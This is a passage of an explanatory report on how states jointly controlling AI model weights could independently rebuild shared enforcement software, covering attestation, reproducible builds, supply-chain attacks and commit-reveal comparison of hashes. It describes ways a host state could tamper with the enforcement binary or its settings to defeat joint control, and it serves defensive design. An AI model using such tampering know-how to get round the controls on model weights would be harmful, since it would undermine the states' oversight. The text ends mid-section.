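# Independent national rebuilding of shared enforcement software, and what to do when a rebuild does not match

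## What a national rebuild can show, and what it cannot

A national rebuild is a check that a state makes on software it shares with other states. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that a computer runs. The state compiles the source code that all the states have agreed on, using its own computers, and compares the result with the binary in use. If the two files are identical to the last bit, the state has good evidence that nobody changed the program between the agreed source code and the binary in use.

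A national rebuild would matter under agreements in which states jointly control advanced AI, through either a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run it) or the computers. Enforcement software would provide part of that control by carrying out the member states' joint decisions, for example by refusing to release weights without the required approvals. Public sources describe no such multinational system in operation. Rebuilding is established practice in parts of the open-source world, but its use between governments to police an AI agreement exists only as a design.

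Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that, by the end of 2024, official contacts between the United States and China had produced a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva and an agreement to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. They describe AI cooperation between the two governments as much more limited than cooperation between the two countries' universities or companies.

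### Seven states and one set of weights

Suppose that seven states share control of one model. Its encrypted weights are stored in a data centre in one of them, the host state. The states have agreed that the machines there may decrypt the weights only after at least five states have signed a request. The enforcement software checks the signatures on a request against a list of seven public keys, which let anyone confirm that a signature came from the key's owner. If at least five signatures are valid, the software hands over the decryption key. The five-state threshold stands for whatever rule the states might choose.

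In the source code, the rule is a single comparison that engineers from all seven states can read and approve. But the binary could use four in that comparison instead of five, which would let the host and three friendly governments open the weights over the objections of the other three. It could also accept an eighth key, known only to the host, whose signature alone is enough. Neither change would be visible in daily use, because a request with five genuine signatures would still go through.

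Reading the binary directly is a poor defence. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) calls executable binaries "digital black boxes" because it is hard to reason about how a program behaves once it has been compiled. The paper adds that checks inside companies don't cover the binary either, because reviewers look at changes to the source and audit reports generally cite a version of the source rather than the file the company ships.

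### The gap that attestation leaves

States can at least find out which file the host's machines have loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes, so two parties can compare large binaries by exchanging hashes. In remote attestation, a chip signs a report containing the hash of the software it has loaded, so that a party elsewhere can check it. In the procedure that Hugenroth and colleagues describe, the party seeking assurance sends a challenge, and the hardware signs it together with the contents of special registers, so an old report cannot be reused to answer a new challenge.

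As the machine starts, it builds up a chain of hashes in the registers. It loads components c₁, c₂ and c₃ in order, for example the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine), the operating system and the enforcement software. For each component cᵢ, it replaces the register's value R with H(R ‖ H(cᵢ)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order, and a state that knows the correct hash of each can compute what the value should be.

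The weak point is the source of those correct hashes. If the host's engineers compiled the enforcement software and announced its hash, attestation confirms only that the machines run the file the host compiled, not that this file was built from the text the seven states reviewed. The host could announce the hash of the four-signature binary, and every attestation report would match it.

A rebuild can link the deployed binary to the agreed source code. Let S be that source code and h the attested hash of the binary deployed on the controlled machines. State i compiles S with its own toolchain (the compiler, linker, libraries and other tools that turn source code into a binary) to get a binary Bᵢ(S), then computes hᵢ = H(Bᵢ(S)). If hᵢ = h, the deployed binary is identical to the one state i built, so it is a faithful translation of S unless state i's tools introduce the same alteration as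 the host's. If hᵢ ≠ h, the state has a mismatch, and it cannot tell from the two hashes alone whose build departed from the source or whether the departure was deliberate.

The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and instructions always produce a bit-for-bit identical binary. Several large projects, including the Debian operating system and the Tor anonymity network, have adopted this practice. Hugenroth and colleagues stress that reproducibility improves security only when independent builders keep checking that the distributed binaries match their own. In the example, each of the six states that do not run the machines would do this checking.

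Where reproducible builds are impractical or costly, Hugenroth and colleagues favour compiling inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot tamper with. The hardware then signs a certificate that ties the hash of the source to the hash of the resulting binary. Their prototype compiled large projects such as the Clang compiler without changes to the code, adding 42 seconds of start-up time and about 14 per cent to the build time. Rival states that rely on such a certificate have to trust the maker of the chip, whereas a rebuild requires trust in at least one rebuilder and its machine, and a state can do the rebuild itself.

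### Who might cheat

The host is the obvious suspect because it controls the build server that produces the official binary. In a well-known 2020 attack, intruders broke into the build server of SolarWinds, whose network management software many government agencies and firms used, and added their own code to its updates. The source code repository stayed clean, so only forensic work on the build machines exposed the change, after customers had installed it. A rebuild works best against this type of attack, because a second party who compiles the same source on an untouched machine gets a different hash. The seven-state case is harder in one respect, since the host may itself be the attacker and could refuse a forensic inspection. But the other six states can see that the hashes differ without access to the server.

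The compiler's supplier could also cheat. If only the host uses a corrupted compiler, the other six will find a mismatch. If all seven download the same corrupted compiler, they will produce the same altered binary and report a match. An attacker could make the corruption permanent through a trusting-trust attack, in which the compiler adds its hidden code to every new version of itself. Hugenroth and colleagues raise a related worry about hardware, that people who rely on several rebuilders cannot easily tell whether they all use processors with the same backdoored firmware.

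Rebuilders may also lie. Each would publish a rebuild report, a signed statement of what it built, the inputs it used and the resulting hash. Once the host has announced the expected hash, a false report of a match is easy to make, because an ally of the host, or a state that did not do the work, can copy the number. A false report of a mismatch is just as easy and could serve a state that wants to delay an unwelcome update. Signatures identify who made a false report but do not prevent it. A state that does its own rebuild is protected from false matches because it need not believe anyone else's report. States that cannot build for themselves remain exposed, as does any joint rule that counts reports.

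The last group is people outside the seven governments. In Hugenroth and colleagues' threat list, an attacker on the network can alter source code, dependencies or tools in transit, and a well-resourced one may obtain valid certificates or take over other parties' servers. An attacker can also show different users different verification results. Such an intruder might corrupt one state's inputs to provoke a mismatch and a quarrel, but an input that all seven share is a more dangerous target.

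The attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, shows how that could happen. The attacker hid a malicious file in the archive from which packagers built the software, but not in the public repository. The attack put servers running OpenSSH, a standard tool for remote login, at risk until it was discovered in 2024. A rebuild from the repository could have revealed the discrepancy, but a rebuild from the archive would have reproduced the attacker's version. The outcome for the seven states would therefore depend on the build specification, which is the agreed list of source code, tools, dependencies, settings and commands. If the specification named the compromised archive, every honest rebuilder would report a match.

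### What proposals for AI agreements say

Writers on AI agreements have seen the general problem, but few spell out this remedy. The fullest treatment of the software and hardware involved is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). It says that states may need each layer of a verification system to be disclosed, and may need to confirm that what runs matches what the supplier disclosed, test it and repair it. For disclosure, it suggests open-source components, a designer and factory that the checking state trusts, or confidential forms of disclosure. For testing, it suggests mathematical proof, attacks by friendly experts and ordinary test cases. The measures for confirmation and repair differ by layer. An asterisk marks measures that Baker and colleagues regard as technically ambitious.

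| Layer | Confirming that the disclosed design is the real one | Dealing with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Application, operating system, hypervisor (the program that keeps virtual machines apart) | Secure boot; secure compiler | Software patches, or withdrawal of cryptographic keys |
| Firmware | The measures for the layers above, together with those for hardware* | The measures for the layers above, or those for hardware* |
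| Hardware | Removing and scanning the chip's layers* and checking the circuits* in a random sample; oversight of manufacturing* | Verification that does not depend on the hardware*; not using it; withdrawal of keys |

The table's only two entries for ordinary software are secure boot, which checks software as the machine starts, and "secure compiler". It does not explain the second term, which could mean a compiler that a state has examined, one that it wrote itself or one with a mathematical proof of correctness. None of these would show that the host had used that compiler, as a rebuild would. Baker and colleagues come closer to the idea of a rebuild when they ask where the reference hashes for attestation should come from if nobody trusts the hardware designer's hashes. One option they give is for the two sides to produce the hashes together, by emulating a correct start-up on a confidential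 computing system. National rebuilds would apply the same principle to the enforcement software, except that each state would work alone.

Their assurance is weaker further down the stack. Firmware helps attest to itself, so malicious firmware could hide its own Trojan (concealed hostile code), much as a corrupted compiler can. They suggest taking chips apart and scanning the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the part that holds the small program that runs first.

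In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how rival states could come to trust one design for a processor that sits beside an AI chip and enforces rules on it. States could vet an existing design, develop a new one together, or have each bloc supply its own version of the same component. In the third case, one processor from each bloc would handle everything in parallel, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. An appendix discusses limiting how long updates stay valid and falling back on a baseline set of rules. Aarne and Petrie think firmware and software are easier to vet after the fact than physical defences, which favours rebuilding for this part of the system.

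*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, goes further on openness. It argues that parts of the verification software must come either from joint teams, as in American and Soviet work on nuclear verification, or from fully public development with prizes for anyone who finds a flaw. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner in joint work may plant a backdoor in what the teams build together. Publishing the source code and rebuilding the software nationally would at least mean that the partner could hide a backdoor only in the source code, where others can look for it.

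*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a sceptical view. It proposes that each side run its own trusted computers on the same data and cross-check the results. It treats software as untrusted, even after inspection, if the relying state did not make it and it does not lend itself to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Read strictly, this means that rebuilding foreign source code domestically would not make the software trusted, since the foreign author may have planted a weakness that reviewers missed. But the program in the seven-state example only checks signatures, counts them and releases a key, so it is small enough to be a plausible candidate for formal verification. A rebuild would then be needed to show that a proof about the source code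 also applies to the running binary.

Cross-checking results also requires the states to share some part of the system. Aarne and Petrie concede that even with rival processors, both blocs would have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares their results. For a decision such as releasing a key, some component has to combine the results, and if that component is software, the states share a binary again.

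None of this is an explicit demand for reproducible builds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements, including the RAND and Oxford papers, into categories that range from on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras to kill-switches and firmware-based licences. No category covers rebuilding the verification software from source. The nearest is rerunning declared workloads, which repeats an AI computation rather than a compilation. The categories are broad, so a proposal could briefly recommend rebuilds without this showing in the tables. Still, licences and kill-switches depend on software, and the omission suggests that the field has given little thought to how states would authenticate it.

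### What a match leaves open

A match establishes that a binary corresponds to its source, but the source may contain errors or deliberate weaknesses. If reviewers from all seven states overlook the same error, all seven rebuilds will reproduce it. Linux still has flaws after decades of scrutiny. Baker and colleagues note that it has millions of lines of code and that researchers found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. They are somewhat reassured that some hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines and that a verification system has a narrow job. Deliberate weaknesses are harder to find than accidental ones. Aarne and Petrie cite the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, whose designs were public. They propose a review in which the designers justify every choice, and rebuilding the software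 cannot replace that review.

Files outside the binary may also control what it does. If the seven public keys are in a separate settings file, the host could add an eighth key without changing the matched binary. The states would have to include such files in both the agreed specification and the attested hashes.

Attestation also depends on a private key embedded in the chip, and Harack and colleagues make their confidence in it conditional on that key being secure. A host that extracted the key could sign a report naming the correct hash while the machine ran something else. Inspection is of limited help, because nobody knows how to image an advanced chip without destroying it or how to prove that two chips are identical. If n devices are compromised and inspectors take apart a random fraction p of all devices, the chance of catching at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Aarne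 and Petrie put the chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised devices at 63 per cent if inspectors take apart one device in a thousand. For a single compromised device the same formula gives 0.1 per cent, and they warn that one may be enough to steal a model.

On the systems that Hugenroth and colleagues examined, attestation guarantees nothing after the machine has started, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running program does not change the reported hash. For firmware, Baker and colleagues list partial solutions, including attestation requests that arrive at random times and require a fast reply, and a hardware counter that would reveal a firmware swap.

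A match also does not show whether the rule is a good one. Baker and colleagues make this distinction for AI agreements in general, noting that states might verify a model stayed below a limit on training computation without knowing whether the limit reduces the danger. In the seven-state case, a faultless binary would release the weights to any five governments that signed, whatever they intended to do with them. It also could not control a copy of the weights kept elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten treat hidden computing capacity as a separate problem from the control of known facilities, and expect it to become unmanageable first as violations require less computing power.

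## Making the build repeatable before anyone relies on it

A rebuild can expose tampering only if honest builders all get the same file. The states should therefore remove accidental differences before deployment, while a mismatch is still an engineering fault and not grounds for an accusation. British examiners of Huawei's network equipment had to work on this problem when the equipment was already in use.

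Lamb and Zacchiroli, in *Reproducible Builds*, trace accidental differences either to the machine around the build, such as its clock or the name of a folder, or to chance inside the build, such as which of several parallel tasks finishes first. Early adopters such as Bitcoin and Tor compiled inside a sealed environment that looks the same on every computer. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to repair the build so that its surroundings don't affect the result, because sealed environments are slow and mostly don't prevent chance effects. The seven states have a further reason to repair the build, since a standard environment is itself a large binary and all seven would have to trust whoever made it.

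### What the build specification has to contain

No AI agreement is known to include a build specification, so this section's account of what one should contain is design reasoning. The closest working model is the file that Debian stores with each package it builds. It records the exact source version, the processor type, the version of every tool installed for the build and the hashes of the results. Another builder recreates the environment from this record, compiles again and compares hashes. *Reproducible, Verifiable, Verified Builds* (2018) defines a verifiable build as one that comes with enough information to repeat it exactly, and the specification supplies that information.

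First, the states should identify the source code by the hash of the version their reviewers read. Each dependency also needs an exact version and a hash. The dependencies are the outside libraries and tools that the build uses, and everything those need in turn. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, examined 134 open-source packages whose rebuilds did not match. Different versions of tools or dependencies were the most common cause, accounting for 47 of the 185 causes they identified. In one case the original builder had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python into C, while the rebuild used version 3.2.6 and produced different C files.

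The instructions can also contradict the build they describe. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga ran their own rebuilding server for Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, and traced 16 failing packages to one such fault (*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, 2025). The packages belong to Certbot, which websites use to obtain security certificates. The build script used the package's version number to determine which version of a library to install, but updated that number only after installing the library. Anyone who followed the finished script therefore got a different library version from the one used in the official build.

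The compiler, linker and standard libraries each need their own hash, because one version number can cover many different binaries. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, found rebuilt Android apps with extra code that only some versions of the Java compiler generate. Using the same compiler for every build makes identical output possible, but that compiler then needs separate checks.

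The settings include the compiler's options, the target processor and every environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to programs). Google accidentally built version 1.21.0 of the Go programming language's toolchain for some ARM processors with the variable GOARM set to 7, so anyone who rebuilds it with the usual value of 6 gets a different file. The commands must be complete and in order, including any that create files before compilation. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt a JavaScript package using only the standard commands, and their rebuild lacked the files that two extra commands had generated in the package's release process.

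The specification should also fix the folder where the build runs, the clock and the locale. The locale is the machine's language and regional settings, which can change how a tool sorts names or writes dates. A well-made build gives the same result whatever these values are, but fixing them helps rebuilders when a build does depend on them.

### Where accidental differences come from

Even with a complete specification, the build can introduce differences of its own. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe the usual causes and their cures.

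| Cause | How it changes the binary | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current date into the file | Delete the date, or give every tool one agreed date |
| Build paths | Error messages and debugging data contain the folder's name, which differs between machines | Compiler options that substitute a relative path |
| File order | The operating system lists files in no guaranteed order, and the linker joins them in that order | Sort the list first |
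| Parallel work | Tasks finish in varying order, and a tool writes down the results as they arrive | Sort the results before writing them |
| Archive metadata | Formats such as .zip and .tar store each file's owner and time of change | Store a fixed owner and the agreed date |
| Randomness | A program goes through a table in arbitrary order, or draws random numbers | Sort the entries; start the random numbers from a fixed seed |
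| Uninitialised memory | Unused gaps in a data structure hold whatever was in memory before | Fill the gaps with zeros |

In November 2023, Drexel and colleagues counted 422 documented problems, of which timestamps accounted for 30 per cent, randomness for 17 per cent and paths for 16 per cent. Even familiar causes are still missed, as when the three researchers found a timestamp in fwupd, the standard program for updating device firmware on Linux. It had probably gone unnoticed because a Python script compressed one file with Python's own library instead of the usual tool. The researchers sent a correction to fwupd's developers, who accepted it, so every Linux distribution could benefit.

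### A one-line program with a date in it

The following C program prints the date on which someone compiled it.

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) { printf("Key release, built %s\n", __DATE__); }
```

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` in the source code with the current date. If state A compiles the program on 5 October 2026, its binary contains the text `Oct  5 2026`. If state B compiles it a day later with the same compiler, options and folder, its binary contains `Oct  6 2026`. The two files differ in only one character, but their SHA-256 hashes look unrelated.

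The usual cure is an environment variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which gives an agreed time as a number of seconds since the start of 1970. According to the Debian Wiki, the GCC compiler uses this value for `__DATE__` when someone has set it. U-Boot's *Reproducible builds*, part of the documentation of a program that starts computers, gives 1672531200 as the value for midnight on 1 January 2023. Both states now run the same two commands:

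```
SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1672531200 gcc -o gate gate.c
sha256sum gate
```

Both binaries contain `Jan  1 2023`, and the toy hash is 625 for each. The files are now byte-for-byte identical, so their SHA-256 hashes also match.

The variable does not cover every case. C also has `__TIMESTAMP__`, the time when the source file last changed, and according to the Debian Wiki, the patch to GCC missed it. A later patch from LLVM, the project behind the rival Clang compiler, covered it. If the two states had copied the source file at different times, a program with `__TIMESTAMP__` could match under Clang but not under GCC, even though everyone had set the agreed date.

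The SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH variable also does not select old versions of dependencies. Reproducible Builds warns in *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* that Debian's package installer does not use the variable to fetch packages from a past date. For dates already stored in files, Reproducible Builds' specification suggests replacing only those later than the agreed time, which keeps the genuine dates of the source files. Deleting the build date is simpler where possible. Lamb and Zacchiroli see little value in the build date, since anyone can compile an old version of a program years later.

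### Signatures, device keys and local settings

A rebuilder cannot reproduce a digital signature without the signer's private key. Android requires a signature on every app and attaches it to the app's package, so F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, takes the developer's signature or finished app as an extra input when it compares builds. The seven states can avoid this problem by comparing builds before signing them and keeping the signature in a separate file. If the signature were inside the binary, they would need a program to strip it out before each comparison, and a faulty or malicious one could also strip out a backdoor, so the comparison would miss it.

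A machine's own key should never be part of the build. The machine can generate the key after installation and keep it in protected storage, where the enforcement software reads it at start-up. Secrets created during a build are dangerous even apart from the matching problem. Drexel and colleagues give the example of a Debian package that shipped with a predictable login secret, a flaw that reproducibility testing exposed.

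Settings need a stricter rule, because a host could use them to change the joint decision process. Values that all sites share, including the five-signature threshold and the seven public keys, belong in the source code, so that they are part of the compared binary. Values that must differ, such as a local network address, can go in a settings file whose hash is part of the attestation. The program should reject any entry that is not on a short list of permitted names, so that adding a public key to the file would have no effect.

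### Choosing the right copy of the source

An exact rebuild from the wrong source is falsely reassuring, as it would have been in the XZ Utils attack. The release archive contained a maliciously altered build script that was not in the public repository. The hidden code was in both places, disguised as test data, but only the altered script unpacked it and inserted it into the finished library.

The hash in the specification must therefore identify what the reviewers read, not a release archive. This means using a full commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the repository, and requiring each country to make its own archive from that commit if it needs one.

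A version label is a poor substitute for a full commit hash. Dietrich and White (2026) point out in *No Snake Oil* that a project can move or delete labels after publication, and that the code-hosting service GitHub advises using full commit hashes for third-party build steps. They also found that two automated rebuilding tools disagreed about the source of version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python package. One tool followed a signed record to the commit that had triggered the release, which came just before the commit that updated the version number, so it produced version 1.5.1.

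Legitimate releases often differ from their repositories too. In Solarin and colleagues' analysis, 38 of the 185 causes were changes that automated release steps made to the source, and another 28 were files those steps generated. Among so many harmless differences, a file added by an attacker attracts little attention. The states could ban such steps for a program they write for a single purpose, so that any difference between the archive and the repository would be suspect.

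### How often rebuilds match in practice

Open-source collections provide large-scale measurements of build repeatability, but the figures are not directly comparable. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) reports on rebuilding software for Nix, a package system that describes each build's inputs precisely. *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (Cox, 2023) announced repeatable builds of the Go compiler and its tools. The project's daily report (Go, 2026) gives the results of a new rebuild.

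| Collection | What was rebuilt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nix (Malka and colleagues) | 709,816 packages from 2017–2023 | 69–91 per cent identical, with an upward trend; over 99 per cent of builds completed |
| Debian (Drexel and colleagues) | One release, for standard PC processors, as of November 2023 | 95.2 per cent identical |
| Arch Linux (Drexel and colleagues) | All packages, as of November 2023 | 75.8 per cent identical |
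| F-Droid (Nanni and colleagues, July 2026) | 18,904 app versions that had matched in an earlier test | 83.7 per cent of builds completed; 94 per cent of those identical |
| Python packages (Dietrich and White, July 2026) | 10,449 releases without compiled parts, using two tools | 68.0 and 56.5 per cent of builds completed; 15.4 and 19.1 per cent of those identical |
| Go toolchain (Go) | Official downloads since version 1.21 | Reproducible by anyone, on any platform, according to the project |

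Debian's test system compares two trial builds with each other, which is easier than matching a file that somebody else built and published. Solarin and colleagues measured the difference by rebuilding 34,005 packages twice each, using only public information. The packages came from four collections, for the programming languages Rust, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Depending on the collection, the two rebuilds were identical to each other in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, but only about 53 to 87 per cent of the completed rebuilds matched the published packages, even when the researchers ignored differences in non-executable content.

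Solarin and colleagues distinguish a build that is only reproducible from a verifiable one, whose inputs an outsider can recover. When they held the set of packages constant, signed records of where a package came from raised the overall success rate by at most 3.6 percentage points. Projects that publish such records did much better than others, but mainly because of how they build and release their software.

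Every version in the F-Droid study's sample had once matched, but about one build in six failed when the researchers tried again, even though they recreated four generations of F-Droid's build machines to give each version a fair chance. Missing dependencies caused 76 per cent of these failures, and in another 10 per cent the source code was no longer available. Nanni and colleagues think Nix does better because it preserves the build environment. Each of the seven states should store its own copy of every input, including the compiler, so that a rebuild never depends on a foreign server still being online.

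Enforcement software should be reproducible more often than the packages in any of these collections, although nobody has measured it. A distribution such as Debian has to work with the build practices of thousands of outside projects, including abandoned ones and a few whose developers refuse to make the necessary changes. Drexel and colleagues noted in 2023 that none of the large Linux distributions enforced reproducibility. The seven states would write one program, choose its few dependencies and refuse any version that could not be reproduced. Bitcoin's developers made their main program reproducible in 2011, and Tor's did the same for their browser in 2013, before Debian's effort got under way.

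Keeping a program small does little to ensure that rebuilds match. Solarin and colleagues found that match rates fell only slightly as packages grew, while the build method made a large difference. Packages that needed compiling for a particular processor did much worse, and enforcement software would probably be in that group. A repeatable compiler isn't enough either. In *Guidelines for reproducible Go binaries* (2026), the Arch Linux developer kpcyrd counted 669 Rust packages that matched and 86 that did not, and apparently put the match rate for Go packages about 20 percentage points lower, even though Go's own toolchain is repeatable. A purpose-built program has an advantage because its developers can design the build for repeatability from the start.

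### Why "equivalent" is not good enough

Given rates like those for Python, some researchers accept files that differ only in harmless ways. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of software for trusted execution environments, calls this semantic reproducibility, which requires the same behaviour but not the same bytes. Solarin and colleagues set out four levels. The first and strictest requires identical files. The second allows differences in packaging details such as file times, and the third also allows differences in documentation and generated metadata. The fourth allows the code itself to differ if analysis shows that it behaves the same way. They did not test the fourth level because the analysis may be incomplete or wrong.

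Dietrich and White built a tool for such comparisons that removes comments, standardises line endings and drops certain metadata, then checks whether what remains is the same. Among rebuilds whose source code they could match, it accepted 60.2 per cent of those from one rebuilding tool and 78.9 per cent of those from the other. They argue that engineers who had to investigate every non-identical file would soon start ignoring the alarms. Accepting equivalent files would also let rebuilders use different versions of a build tool, which could matter to states that distrust each other's suppliers.

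An attacker can hide a change in whatever the comparison leaves out. Dietrich and White found a version of this problem in their own design: a malicious package could include forged entries that look like the tool's internal hashes. Their tool renames such entries and issues a warning. They consider the worry about wrongly accepted packages largely unjustified, because their rules remove only information that cannot affect behaviour, but they concede that the rules have been checked only by hand. Solarin and colleagues are more cautious and do not treat a match at the looser levels as proof that the remaining differences are harmless.

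That may be acceptable for triage in a public software library, where most differences are innocent. In the seven-state case, though, the host might help write the source code and produce the official binary. Suppose the comparison skips the build date, and an obscure line of source code lowers the threshold to four signatures if that date falls before a certain year. The host could then set an early date and still pass the test. The agreed rule and a corrupt one could also differ by a single bit, since 5 is 101 in binary and 4 is 100.

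Identical binaries also remove the need to persuade a suspicious government that a difference is harmless. The states should therefore accept only an exact match, and use equivalence tools to help engineers find the cause of a difference.

### An acceptance test before deployment

Some projects already make reproducibility a condition of release. F-Droid does not publish an app marked as reproducible if its own build fails to match the developer's, and Bitcoin Core and Tor Browser test new releases before making them public. Debian's system offers a model for testing builds. It compiles each package twice, in environments that deliberately differ in more than 30 ways. For example, the second machine's clock is 18 months ahead, its name, language and operating system kernel are different, and its file system lists files in reverse order. If the results are still identical, the package almost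 certainly does not depend on any of these features.

A test for enforcement software could combine these practices. The states would first fix the source code and build specification by hash. Each would then build the program on its own machines from its own stored copies of the inputs, with the network disconnected so that any unlisted download would make the build fail. They would all use the same compiler and options, because changing these can legitimately change the binary. They should vary everything else, including the folder, user name, clock, language, file order, number of processor cores and processor model.

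Two builds per state may not be enough to catch rare chance effects. If such an effect changes the result in a fraction p of builds, the probability that n builds all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an effect that appears in one build out of 20, ten builds would miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and 60 builds about 5 per cent of the time. Sixty builds of a small program take little computing time, and the seven states could each run eight or nine of them.

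A version could be deployed only if every build gave the same hash. If any hash differed, engineers would find the cause and correct the source code or the specification, and all seven states would repeat the whole test on the corrected version.

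## Carrying out the rebuilds and comparing the results

Once trial builds of the enforcement software all give the same hash, a rebuild can serve as evidence about the host's machines. Open-source projects have rebuilt other people's binaries for years, but most of their rebuilders start from a published file whose hash anyone can read. Rival governments need a stricter order of steps, because a state might gain from claiming a build it never did. The order below is based on design reasoning, although open-source projects already practise most of the individual steps.

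### The order of steps

The procedure starts once the host has built the official binary from the agreed build specification and has told nobody its hash. Every other state then follows the same steps.

1. It fetches the build specification and all the inputs on the list, including the compiler.
2. It computes the hash of each file and checks it against the specification and against the copy in its own archive. Any difference stops the rebuild.
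3. It carries the files to a freshly installed machine that it controls and that has no network connection, and runs the listed commands there.
4. It computes the hash of the resulting binary and publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the result without disclosing it. The host does the same for the official binary.
5. When all the commitments are in, or a deadline has passed, every state reveals its hash.
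6. If the hashes agree, the host loads the binary, and each state compares its own hash with the one that the machines attest to.

From then on, a state can check the machines as often as it likes by comparing each new attestation report with the hash it already has. It needs to rebuild the software only when there is a new version.

The archive in step 2 guards against accidents as well as attacks. *Reproducible Builds, a very brief summary of the last 12 years* (Levsen, 2025) reports that Debian's rebuilders depend on a public archive of old package versions, which did not work properly from 2019 to 2024. Debian's public rebuilding service began only in the third quarter of 2024. *vienna2025* (Candau, 2025), a set of notes from that year's Reproducible Builds summit, mentions a recent mix-up in which one package name led to different content in two build environments. A state that knows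 the hash of the right file would notice such an error and could then take the file from any source, even one it distrusts.

The machine in step 3 should contain only what the specification lists. Reproducible Builds (2024) points out in its Hamburg summit notes that Debian's build records omit some installed tools, such as fakeroot, which lets a build act as if it had administrator rights. An unlisted program can change how a package builds just by being installed. The machine never has to connect to a network, even to deliver its result, because a SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, which an operator can read off the screen and type into another computer.

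### Why each state commits before it reveals

In an example involving three of the states, State A is the host and has altered the official binary, State B rebuilds honestly, and State C copies instead of rebuilding. The agreed source code compiles to a binary with hash h, but the altered binary has hash t.

If the states publish their hashes in turn, A announces t, B publishes h and C copies t. Two of the three reports match the altered binary, so B's build looks faulty. Nobody can detect the copying, because a copied hash is identical to a computed one.

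With commitments, C has to publish something before it sees anyone else's hash, and it cannot guess a 256-bit number. If C builds the program, it gets h and helps to expose A. Otherwise it must either commit to an invented number that will match nobody else's or miss the deadline.

Whether this works depends on the formula. If each state publishes only the hash of its result, C can copy A's hash, H(t), without knowing t. When A reveals t, C can reveal it too, and the check succeeds.

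Adding the state's name stops this trick. State i now publishes H(i ‖ hᵢ), and C cannot compute H(C ‖ t) until it knows t. But if A has privately passed t to C, C can still compute H(B ‖ t) and compare it with B's commitment before making its own. If they match, B's build also gave t, and C can safely claim the same result. If they differ, C knows that a dispute is coming and can claim that its machine broke.

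A random value makes that test impossible. Each state draws a secret 256-bit random number rᵢ and publishes

cᵢ = H(i ‖ hᵢ ‖ rᵢ).

C cannot check t against B's commitment without B's random number, which B keeps secret until the reveal. B then publishes h and the random number, and everyone recomputes the commitment. B cannot switch to another hash at that point, because finding different values that produce the same commitment is infeasible with a sound hash function. The name is still necessary, because without it C could copy A's entire commitment and repeat t and A's random number as soon as A revealed them.

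A state that dislikes what the others reveal might refuse to reveal its own hash. The states should agree beforehand that an unopened commitment stays on record and does not count as a match. The hash must also be secret when the states commit. Since the acceptance test would otherwise reveal it, the states should use commitments in that test too, and the final successful round can also serve as the rebuild. A state that joins later can still build the software for its own assurance, but it cannot prove to the others that it did.

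Commitments do not stop allies from cheating together. If A gives t to C and C is willing to vouch for it, C can commit to t like any honest builder, and a joint count of reports would then include one too many in A's favor. Open-source rebuilders do not appear to use commitments, probably because most of them check a file that is already public.

### What a rebuild report contains

Existing records of rebuilds are short. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system of the same name for collecting rebuild results. Each entry has six fields: an entry number, the user, the build recipe, the output's location, the output's hash and a signature. Participants in the 2024 summit drafted a similar record with the type of builder, fingerprints of the recipe and the result, and possibly a signature. They disagreed about adding the time of the build, since nobody can verify when a rebuilder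 did its work.

Seven governments would need more, because they may have to explain a disagreement to one another. The following list is a proposal.

| Content | Reason |
|---|---|
| The state's name and public key | Others can check who signed |
| Name and version of the program | The state vouches that this source produces this particular program |
| Hash of the build specification | Fixes the source code, settings and commands |
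| Hash of every input used, including each tool | Names and version numbers are only as reliable as the server that turns them into files |
| Hash of every output file | Anyone can repeat the comparison |
| Processor, firmware and operating system of the build machine | Helps to explain a mismatch and reveals shared suppliers |
| The random value and a pointer to the commitment | Anyone can recompute the commitment |
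| A log of the build, also when it fails | Separates a build that broke from one that gave a different binary |
| Signature over all of the above | The state cannot later deny the report |

Recording the hash of the output matters more than recording whether it matched. In 2024 rebuilderd, the most widely used rebuilding program for Linux distributions, recorded only whether a rebuild had succeeded, plus a list of differences if it had not. A recorded match is of little use if the host showed that state a different file from the one on the machines. If the hash is recorded, any other state can redo the comparison.

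Signed reports can still disappear if one party stores them. The states should therefore keep them in a log to which anyone can add but from which nobody can remove anything unnoticed. Such logs rest on a tree of hashes. With four reports, the log first hashes each one to get L₁ to L₄ and then computes a single root:

root = H( H(L₁ ‖ L₂) ‖ H(L₃ ‖ L₄) ).

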